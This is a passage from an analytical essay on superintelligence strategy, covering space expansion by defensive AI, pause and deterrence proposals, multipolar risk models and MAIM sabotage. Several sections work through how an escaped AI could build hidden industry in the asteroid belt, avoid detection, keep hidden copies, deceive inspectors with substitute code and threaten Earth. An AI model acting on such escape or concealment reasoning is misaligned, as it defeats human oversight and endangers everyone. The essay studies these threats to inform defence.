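Christiano considers the first of these the most important. A refusal to expand into space is closest to the last. In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI devotes everything to influencing the future while people devote only a tenth, so the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Owners who stay on Earth are a more extreme case, because they invest nothing in what may be the largest source of influence. Human fragility makes this worse, because an AI based in the belt could threaten to ruin Earth and people could not make the same threat in return.

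Much therefore depends on how broadly owners word their instructions. A critic argued that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will lose to one that plans for itself. Christiano replied that an aligned AI would serve its user's broader wishes, such as gaining influence and keeping control of it, as well as the immediate task. An AI told to do that would probably advise its owner to expand, or at least warn what the owner could lose by staying on Earth. But an AI told only to protect a bank's computers would not have that task, and most defensive systems may have similarly narrow instructions.

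### Where companies and armed forces are already going

The premise that defensive AI would stay on Earth already looks doubtful if taken literally. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres. Google plans to test its AI chips on two prototype satellites by early 2027. In May 2025 China launched the first twelve satellites of a computing network that its developers hope to expand to 2,800.

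SpaceX also has ambitions beyond Earth orbit. When it bought the AI company xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk wrote that factories on the Moon could build AI satellites and launch them into deep space with an electromagnetic catapult. He thought they could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing a year. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power in total. At the lower rate, it would take about four months for the satellites to exceed the 170 terawatts that a beam would need to scorch all of Earth's land in ten days. The satellites would carry computers instead of lasers, and nobody has yet built a factory on the Moon, but the plan makes it clear that SpaceX does not intend to keep its AI on Earth.

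Armed forces are also expanding their role in space. In May 2025 President Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit, and put its cost at $175 billion. The US Space Force awarded the first contracts for prototype interceptors later that year. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit the interceptors, because they would not carry weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine's new Space Forces and the bodyguard satellites that several countries are planning also show that governments change military mandates when they see a threat in orbit.

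The United States aims by 2030 to have begun building a permanent outpost on the Moon and to have a nuclear reactor ready to launch there. China plans to land people on the Moon by 2030 and then build a research station with Russia and other partners. Both projects would give governments experience of generating power and building away from Earth, though neither is a self-replicating industry.

These plans would not necessarily protect anyone from a factory in the asteroid belt. Even at its closest, the middle of the belt is about 700 times as far away as the Moon. Private investment in asteroid mining amounts to tens of millions of dollars, a tiny fraction of the announced cost of Golden Dome. One of the leading companies, AstroForge, lost contact with its first deep-space craft soon after launch in 2025. Neither companies nor armies have much reason to be in the belt yet, because they expect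 few customers or enemies there.

No agency is responsible for looking for hostile factories in deep space, let alone destroying them. The agencies that look for dangerous asteroids come closest to having a mandate to watch deep space. NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope due for launch in 2027, might notice warm, dark collectors if they came close enough, but it is meant to find natural objects.

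Expansion by human institutions could also help an attacker, because it would put much of the equipment the attacker needed in space along with the defensive AI. For example, if an escaped AI could take over mining machines that a company already had on the Moon, it would not have to get its own off Earth.

### The movement to slow down and keep control

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower improvement in the capabilities of AI models, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in November that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. The law would also control the pace of development at the frontier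 and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human guidance.

The proposed speed limit is a wait between training a frontier model and using it to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will begin with 14 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

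The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres per hour. He had earlier described Amodei's proposal as slowing to 50, but now says 85 would be more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, while the proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months.

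On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Britain hopes to reach during its G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In testimony to a parliamentary committee, transcribed in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had found evidence that developers' use of AI to build their next models was speeding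 up progress, but thought it highly uncertain how far this would go.

Neither plan deals with expansion into space, so they are only indirect evidence that owners would keep their systems on Earth. The British principle has the clearest implications. An order from Earth takes about 15 to 31 minutes to reach the middle of the asteroid belt, and an inspector would take months. People could approve each stage of a factory's growth but could not intervene quickly if something went wrong. A government that took the first guardrail strictly might refuse to license self-replicating industry in the belt, even for defence.

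Amodei's reasoning could also support expansion. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. A government that accepted this argument would probably also want to match a rival's industry in space. Amodei adds that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, which is an argument for giving those systems enough freedom to defend against it.

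The proposals also have little legal force so far. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, though this could change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Anthropic's voluntary measures suggest that a cautious owner might delay for weeks or months, but not that it would refuse permanently. A six-week delay would let a rival grow by only about 13% if industry doubled every eight months, but 2.6-fold if it doubled every month.

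Owners would probably allow their AI systems into space for profit, prestige or defence against a familiar enemy. The greater danger is that nobody would have the job of finding and stopping a hostile industry in deep space, and that governments would take too long to assign it. This premise is narrower than the original argument's, but it is true today.

### What a pause would cost

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests three remedies: a pause in AI development, a decisive act by an aligned AI, or defensive systems whose owners intend to occupy enough of space and of weaponisable science. A worldwide pause would work while it lasted, because no hostile superintelligence would exist to escape. Its success would not depend on whether attack or defence is easier, which nobody can currently say with confidence.

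A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long pause could cause many such deaths. The pause would have to cover everyone, because if careful developers stopped while others carried on in secret, the first superintelligence would be more likely to belong to somebody reckless. Otto and SammyDMartin think that governments with political support could block AI projects fairly easily before deployment, but judged in 2025 that the public was not aware enough of the problem to provide that support.

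A pause would also change nothing about space unless governments used the time to prepare. Without superintelligence, they could build telescopes to search the belt, agree on who has jurisdiction over machines made there, and give an agency the authority to act. Otherwise, they would still face the same gap in mandates when the pause ended.

### What a decisive act would cost

An aligned AI strong enough to prevent all dangerous rivals could end the contest before anyone reached the belt. According to the space post, people would first have to be able to align a superintelligence. If they were wrong about its alignment, they might have no independent system left to correct it.

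Stopping every attempt to build unaligned superintelligence would also be hard to authorise. The Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out* considers it realistic that an aligned AI would be strong enough to help defend against unaligned superintelligence but too weak, or not authorised, to stop every attempt to build one. A security company or police force could not lawfully shut down laboratories all over the world, and an army that tried would be attacking other countries. Even an AI that governed one state would have no legal authority over the others.

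If an AI succeeded in holding space, whoever controlled it would have power over everyone else, so people would have to trust its owner as well as the AI. Action on Earth alone would come too late if a hostile AI had already begun building in the asteroid belt, because the defenders would still have to go there and destroy its machines.

### What holding space would cost

The remaining remedy is to give defensive AI a mandate to hold space, which it lacks. This builds on what companies and governments already want to do, and it requires neither a worldwide halt nor an attack on rivals. But an owner with enough resources in space to block every decisive weapon might also be able to build one.

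How many owners could be safe at once depends on the resources needed for attack relative to defence. If attack takes c times as many resources as defence, each owner needs at least 1/(1 + c) of the available resources to withstand all the others combined, so at most 1 + c owners can be safe. That means two owners if attack and defence take equal resources, and four if attack takes three times as many. If attack takes fewer resources than defence, only one owner can be safe, and the remedy would concentrate power, which it was meant to prevent.

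Even with four or more owners, countries without a share would depend on the owners' goodwill. One argument for such an arrangement is that the owners might be so rich that a few generous ones could keep everybody comfortable with a tiny part of their income, but nobody else could make them keep giving.

Governments would have to abandon one of the most important limits on warfare, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, to fully follow the post's rule of weaponising new science. The convention allows research on protection against disease but forbids developing biological weapons, so a lawful defender could prepare vaccines against an engineered plague but could not build the plague as a weapon. Governments would do better to develop only defences.

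A narrower mandate would authorise an agency to watch the asteroid belt, inspect new industry and destroy dangerous installations while they were small. The rest of the Solar System could then stay unclaimed. But current law would rarely allow the agency to destroy other people's property before they had attacked anyone. The agency would also have to distinguish weapons programmes from mines, and owners would suspect it of favouring whichever government controlled it.

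Holding space also conflicts with a proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord. He recommends that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a long time reflecting on what it values before it settles the stars. Otherwise, people might fill the galaxy with something they later regret, and their choices could be permanent. If defenders must race to occupy the Solar System, the race may determine who controls its resources long before the reflection is over.

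Ord puts safety first, which leaves some room for compromise. Defenders could secure the Solar System without sending settlers to other stars, and leave most of its material unused until people had decided what to do with it. In Christiano's terms, they would be gathering flexible influence. But they would have to spend perhaps centuries stopping anyone who did not want to wait. When the reflection ended, the owners of the defensive systems could still ignore its result.

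## What several rival superintelligences imply for human extinction

Dividing space among several owners makes sense only if several superintelligences are safer for people than one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that they probably are, because humanity would not have to depend entirely on a single system.

### Many advocates or one winner

Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values rather than merely obeying its owner. If one system defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer in the second case, because some systems would advocate for them. Even if few systems were aligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

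This comparison depends on how much a minority of aligned systems can achieve. The table gives the chance of meeting three possible requirements for human safety, assuming each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| What safety requires | One system, 10% likely to be aligned | Ten systems, each 10% likely | One system, 90% likely | Ten systems, each 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
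| At least one aligned system | 10% | 65% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| At least half aligned | 10% | 0.16% | 90% | 99.99% |
| All aligned | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 90% | 35% |

Whether ten superintelligent systems are safer than one depends on the balance between offence and defence. Ten are much safer if a single aligned system can protect everybody, but much more dangerous if a single hostile one can kill everybody, even when each is 90% likely to be aligned. With ten equally strong systems, a single aligned one could withstand the other nine together only if attack took at least nine times as many resources as defence. A lower ratio could be enough if the nine also fought each other.

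The systems' chances of being aligned are probably not independent either, because developers learn from one another and train their systems in similar ways. Their alignment methods may all work or all fail. If they always succeeded or failed together, ten systems would offer the same 10% chance as one. More varied systems would reduce this problem, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that such systems would also have more to gain from trading with each other. But variety would make it harder to align them all by the same method.

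People could also die as bystanders in a war between AI systems, even if many of the systems were aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if long wars are likely enough, gambling on a single winner might be safer. For example, if a world of many systems has a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone, humanity has less than a 10% chance of surviving 230 years. A single winner with a 10% chance of being aligned would give humanity a better chance over that period, if an aligned winner could prevent all later wars.

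In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge, who argued that space favours defenders, gives another reason to prefer many systems. Alignment has to work the first time if there is a single all-powerful system, but with many, developers can learn from a badly aligned system and align its successors better. Millidge points out that researchers in 2015 could hardly have devised a way to align GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without seeing it or its predecessors. After several years of trial and error with earlier models, they had methods that worked fairly well.

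Millidge thinks that a group of superintelligences could contain a hostile one, much as societies contain criminals, if enough of them were aligned and attack was no easier than defence. But they might not be able to reach a hostile system in the asteroid belt as police can reach criminals.

Competition could also weaken alignment over time. Millidge worries that systems which spend everything on expansion will outgrow those that spend something on people. Suppose two systems start with equal industries and grow in proportion to what they reinvest. One reinvests everything, and the other gives a tenth of its output to people. By the time the first has doubled 55 times, enough to turn one square kilometre of collectors into a full Dyson swarm, the second will be about 45 times smaller. The second could avoid falling behind by growing first and helping people later, provided its values did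 not change in the meantime. Millidge doubts they would stay the same, because AI systems will keep learning from each other, and almost any random change in their values would take them further from human ones.

### When one system can defeat the rest

A world of many systems lasts only if no system can disable the others before they have defences. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and defence combined (AT < LT + DT). The time each system needs to become capable of acting at all cancels out, because both need it.

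Their example with at least a 92% chance of a single winner has a lag of months, an attack of days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. They assign a 91% probability to the lag being longer than the attack, so that the attack ends before the follower can start a defence. They assign another 1% to cases where the lag is shorter than the attack but the defence is longer than the attack. In the remaining 8%, the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defence, but it might still take less time than the two combined, so 92% is a lower bound.

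The model leaves out bargaining, third parties and failed defences. It assumes that the leader always attacks and the follower always defends. Both know which of them is ahead, and each acts only once, without knowing the other's choice.

The chance of a single winner depends heavily on these times. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance is only about 0.3%. An attack that first requires an industry in the asteroid belt would be slow, but a defence in space would be slow too, so this example, with its fast defence, may not fit.

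Take a hypothetical case, with figures chosen only for illustration. An attack from space takes 24 months to prepare, and a defence takes 18. If the defenders' AI lags 12 months behind, their defence is ready after

12 + 18 = 30 months,

six months too late. If it lags by three months, the defence is ready after 21 months, with three to spare.

If the owners in the second case take four months to authorise a defence in space, it is ready after 25 months and the attacker wins by one month. In the model, a delay in a legislature has the same effect as an equally long delay in a laboratory. With leading developers only months apart, a slow decision could easily cause a longer delay than inferior technology. Defenders with a 12-month lag could still win, but only if they did more than six months of the work in advance, for example by building telescopes and interceptors before they had a superintelligence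 to run them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a similar handicap, the "alignment tax". Making a system safe may leave it slightly less capable, and aligned systems would then need more time for everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each system its own times in the model, so that defenders that must wait for permission would have longer defence times than attackers that need none.

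### How the risk grows with the number of attackers

Suppose that n independent actors each have a chance p of launching an unstoppable attack in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the risk grows quickly with the number of actors:

| Number of actors | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63% |
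| 100 | 63% | 99.996% |

If the actors are independent and p stays the same, a world with a hundred such actors would almost certainly have an attack within a decade. The calculation supports Herd's fear that somebody will eventually attack if the number of powerful systems keeps growing, but both assumptions are doubtful.

Actors who run similar AI systems and read the same news will tend to be tempted to attack at the same time. If they always attacked together or not at all, the yearly risk would be 1% however many there were. If their decisions are only partly linked, the risk is between 1% and what it would be if they acted independently. Linked decisions also make a simultaneous attack by several actors more likely, and that would be harder to survive.

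The chance p probably changes with the number of rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a system with many rivals has more reason to defend itself and less to attack. To become the single winner, it must defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90% chance of defeating each rival, it would have only a 35% chance of defeating all of them if there were ten, and about a 0.003% chance if there were a hundred. It may also be unsure whether it is the leader. If it prepares an attack when it should have been preparing a defence, a rival that was ahead all along could destroy it.

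Adding rivals makes the world safer only if each one's chance of causing extinction falls faster than the number of rivals rises. With ten actors instead of one, that chance would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1% to keep the total risk at 1%, so a modest increase in caution would not be enough.

An attacker also has less reason for caution when it attacks from space. An attacker that breaks into computer networks has to defeat each network separately, but a beam that scorches all of Earth's land takes the same energy whether ten rivals are there or a hundred. Extra defenders would deter such an attack only if some of them were also in space, or if they improved the chance of noticing it in time.

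The relevant number of rivals, n, may be fairly small at first, because few organisations can launch mining machines into deep space, however many own a superintelligence. It would grow as launches became cheaper. More AI projects would make a single winner less likely, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that the world needs more of them. More projects would also make it harder for humanity to decide against building dangerous systems, and to find and disable them.

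### Extinction compared with loss of control

Losing a war against a superintelligence would probably end people's control over their future, but it would not necessarily kill them all. An attack that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave about 800,000 people alive, and several attacks from space might leave at least that many.

A beam that scorched all of Earth's land in ten days would pass over each place for only a few seconds, so people in basements, tunnels, mines and submarines could survive it. Hunger would be the greater danger afterwards, since the crops would have burned and smoke might darken the sky for months. An asteroid ten kilometres across, about as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would also darken the sky for a long time, but groups with stored food could survive. An asteroid 100 kilometres across might kill everyone, but it would take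 about a thousand times as much pushing to steer into Earth. If a swarm blocked all sunlight, a few people might survive beside nuclear reactors or hot springs, but only as long as their equipment lasted.

To kill everyone, an attacker would probably have to keep attacking after its first strike. It could boil away the oceans, but doing that in ten years would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ watts, roughly 70 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A swarm just large enough to scorch the land would have to double another 16 times to produce that much power. This would take 16 months if it doubled monthly and nearly 11 years if it doubled every eight months. Sending machines to hunt down the survivors would take far fewer resources, and people without industry or AI could do little to stop them. Extinction would therefore depend more on what the attacker wanted than on the strength of its first weapon.

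Even an attacker that did not fear a future rival might unintentionally kill most people by destroying the power stations and data centres that the defensive systems run on. An AI that cared nothing for people might take Earth's sunlight or material.

Sparing people would take only a tiny fraction of a full swarm's power, plus whatever its owner used to make sure that nobody built another AI. An attacker that valued human life even slightly might accept that loss. The survivors would then live under permanent surveillance, with no say in the future.

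An attacker could also use living people as hostages while aligned systems were still fighting it. If it killed everyone, it would have nothing left to threaten those systems with, and they might fight on regardless of losses. This protection would disappear once the attacker had beaten its last rival. A human attacker's victory would more probably lead to tyranny than extinction, if only because the attacker would have friends and relatives on Earth. An AI with its own goals is the greater threat to human survival, especially if it fears new rivals and sees no value in people.

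### Why rivals might fail to make a bargain

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so even enemies usually have a reason to avoid it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to ask when peace between people and AI would fail.

Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100. The AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 whoever won. On average, the AI would get 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and humanity would get 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

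Goldstein thinks three problems could easily prevent such a deal. One is that each side may be too confident of winning. If the AI believes its chance is 80%, it will demand at least 70, and if people believe theirs is 60%, they will demand at least 50. The demands add up to 120, so no division can satisfy both. Such mistakes are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't see how an AI reasons, and a war between people and AI would have no precedent.

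Power may also shift. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 50% now but will soon be 90%. People can expect 40 from fighting today, but later the AI could insist on at least 80 and leave them no more than 20. Unless it can bind itself not to do this, people have a reason to attack while they still can.

Finally, the two sides may lack obvious limits to agree on. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities and civilians, or to keep the fighting within certain borders, because both sides have cities, civilians and borders. An AI may have none of these, so such an agreement would protect only people.

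Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and AI systems that analyse information as people do. Governments could also give AI systems physical territory, or let them take part in democratic politics. Goldstein applies the model only to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. When one side is vastly stronger, it would lose so little in a war that it has hardly any reason to bargain.

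Moving to the asteroid belt would make most of these problems worse. The AI's industry could double every few months, so the power shift would be large and fast. A division of resources that is fair today might look absurdly generous towards people a few years later. Giving the AI the belt would create a clear border, but it would also give it the materials for a decisive weapon. A deal limiting the area of the AI's collectors would be better because both sides could measure that area, though people would still have to be able to enforce the limit.

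Bargains between two AI systems face similar difficulties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a follower has no reason to make concessions to the leader in exchange for peace, because the concessions would make the leader stronger and it could still attack.

Superintelligences might overcome this in ways that people can't, such as by inspecting each other's code, or by jointly building a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals and handing power to it. If one of ten equally strong systems was aligned, humanity's share of such a compromise might be a tenth of the available resources. A tenth of the Sun's output is more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so people could live very well on it. But if none of the systems was aligned, they might make peace at humanity's expense.

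Nobody has shown that such agreements would work, and distance would make them harder to check. A system in the belt could send its code for inspection while a different system ran its factories. The agreements would have a better chance of working if the parties made them before anyone left, and sent only machines that their joint successor controlled.

Promises between governments have a related weakness. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney doubts that a country could do anything now to bind itself after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries could no longer pressure it. One possible exception is to train its AI both to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI without the same rule. The AI would carry this safeguard into space, but rivals would need a way to check that it was there.

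### Making an attack riskier for the attacker

Even rivals who can't trust each other may hold back if a failed attack would cost them enough. Let V be the value of victory to an attacker, N the value of not attacking and F the value of an attack that fails. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's version of the model with choices, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

(N − F) / (V − F).

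If an attacker values victory at 100, peace at 50 and failure at 40, it needs only a 17% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If other countries and AI systems can punish a failed attack so severely that its value falls to −100, the attacker needs a 75% chance. Lowering the value of victory also deters attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building systems whose goals have an upper limit, so that ruling the world would be worth little more to them than living in peace.

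Their examples of punishment are retaliation and refusal to trade. An AI in the asteroid belt might care about trade while it still needed computer chips from Earth. Once it could make everything itself and had hidden copies of itself elsewhere, it might lose almost nothing if an attack failed. F would then be nearly equal to N, and the AI would have a reason to attack even if it had little chance of winning.

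An attacker must also avoid discovery at every stage of its preparations, because defenders need to notice only one. Security writers call this the attacker's dilemma. A swarm that started with one square kilometre of collectors would have to double about 21 times before it could scorch Earth's land in ten days. If defenders had a 5% chance of recognising the threat during each doubling, they would have a 66% chance of recognising it over all 21.

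The early stages matter most, because defenders would probably win only while the swarm was smaller than about 100 square kilometres. It would reach that size in about seven doublings, and the chance of recognising it by then would be 30%. To raise this to 90%, defenders would need a 28% chance of recognising it during each doubling. Unlike a human conspiracy, an AI that works with copies of itself has no employees who might expose it by talking to a journalist.

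### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for keeping peace among rivals is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and end with missile strikes on data centres.

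Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works by pre-emption. States would act when a project became threatening, without waiting for anyone to use it as a weapon. This differs from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off that the name recalls, in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is a large number of AI systems developing the next generation of AI entirely on their own. They think sabotage is feasible because the most advanced AI depends on fragile supplies of chips and on data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily underground.

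Critics doubt that states could see the danger in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states that count chips and data centres may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. The United States might also see China preparing an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack without cause. If each side feared such a mistake by the other, both would feel pressure to strike first.

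Other critics doubt that the threat is strong enough. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project and force its owner to spend heavily on protection. It could also push developers towards safer methods if rivals reserved the worst attacks for the riskiest research.

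In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, since their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that it would sabotage American development and delay it by at least six months. If that happened, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as described.

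MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. They make it possible to ask what would change if the rival had left Earth:

| Condition | Difficulty on Earth | If the rival is in the asteroid belt |
|---|---|---|
| A rival can't get what it wants without crossing the red line | AI research advances gradually, so a rival can approach the line in small steps | A solar-powered beam needs large collectors, but a guided asteroid or a fusion-powered weapon does not |
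| Others can monitor the line | Research is hard to observe from abroad | Telescopes could find large collectors if someone looked for them |
| They can explain it clearly | "Automated research" is hard to define | A limit on collecting area is easy to state |
| They are able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably only delays a project | Possible while the industry is small, if weapons are ready |
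| They are willing to carry it out | An open attack could start a war | Easier if the machines belong to no state |
| The threat outweighs the gain | A delay is minor compared with world domination | Losing its only factory would hurt a rival, but losing one of many would not |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may make leaders reckless | Nobody knows how a hostile AI would weigh them |

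The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would stop working once the rival had left Earth. Agents couldn't cut the cables of a data centre in the asteroid belt, missiles would take months to arrive, and a chip embargo would fail against an AI that made its own chips. But the red line would be clearer in space than on Earth, because a large field of collectors is easier to see than a change in a laboratory's research methods. Defenders with telescopes and interceptors already in place might therefore find it easier to deter a rival from building a hostile factory than from running a secret research project. Arnold's problem of false alarms would remain, because a legitimate mining company would also need collectors.

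MIRI recommends drawing red lines earlier, at things outsiders can monitor, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. The launch of self-replicating machinery into deep space would suit this approach well. Few organisations could attempt it, rockets are conspicuous, and a state could stop a launch on the ground with far less force than it would need later. States would have to let each other inspect their payloads, which they might refuse to do for military launches.

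Researchers at RAND have proposed less threatening alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, mutual assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it.

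Resilience against an attack from space would mean putting some of the defensive systems, and eventually some people, away from Earth, so that an attacker could not eliminate all its opponents by burning one planet. But this would also make those systems impossible for other states to sabotage, so those states would have to trust the systems' owners or build their own defences in space.
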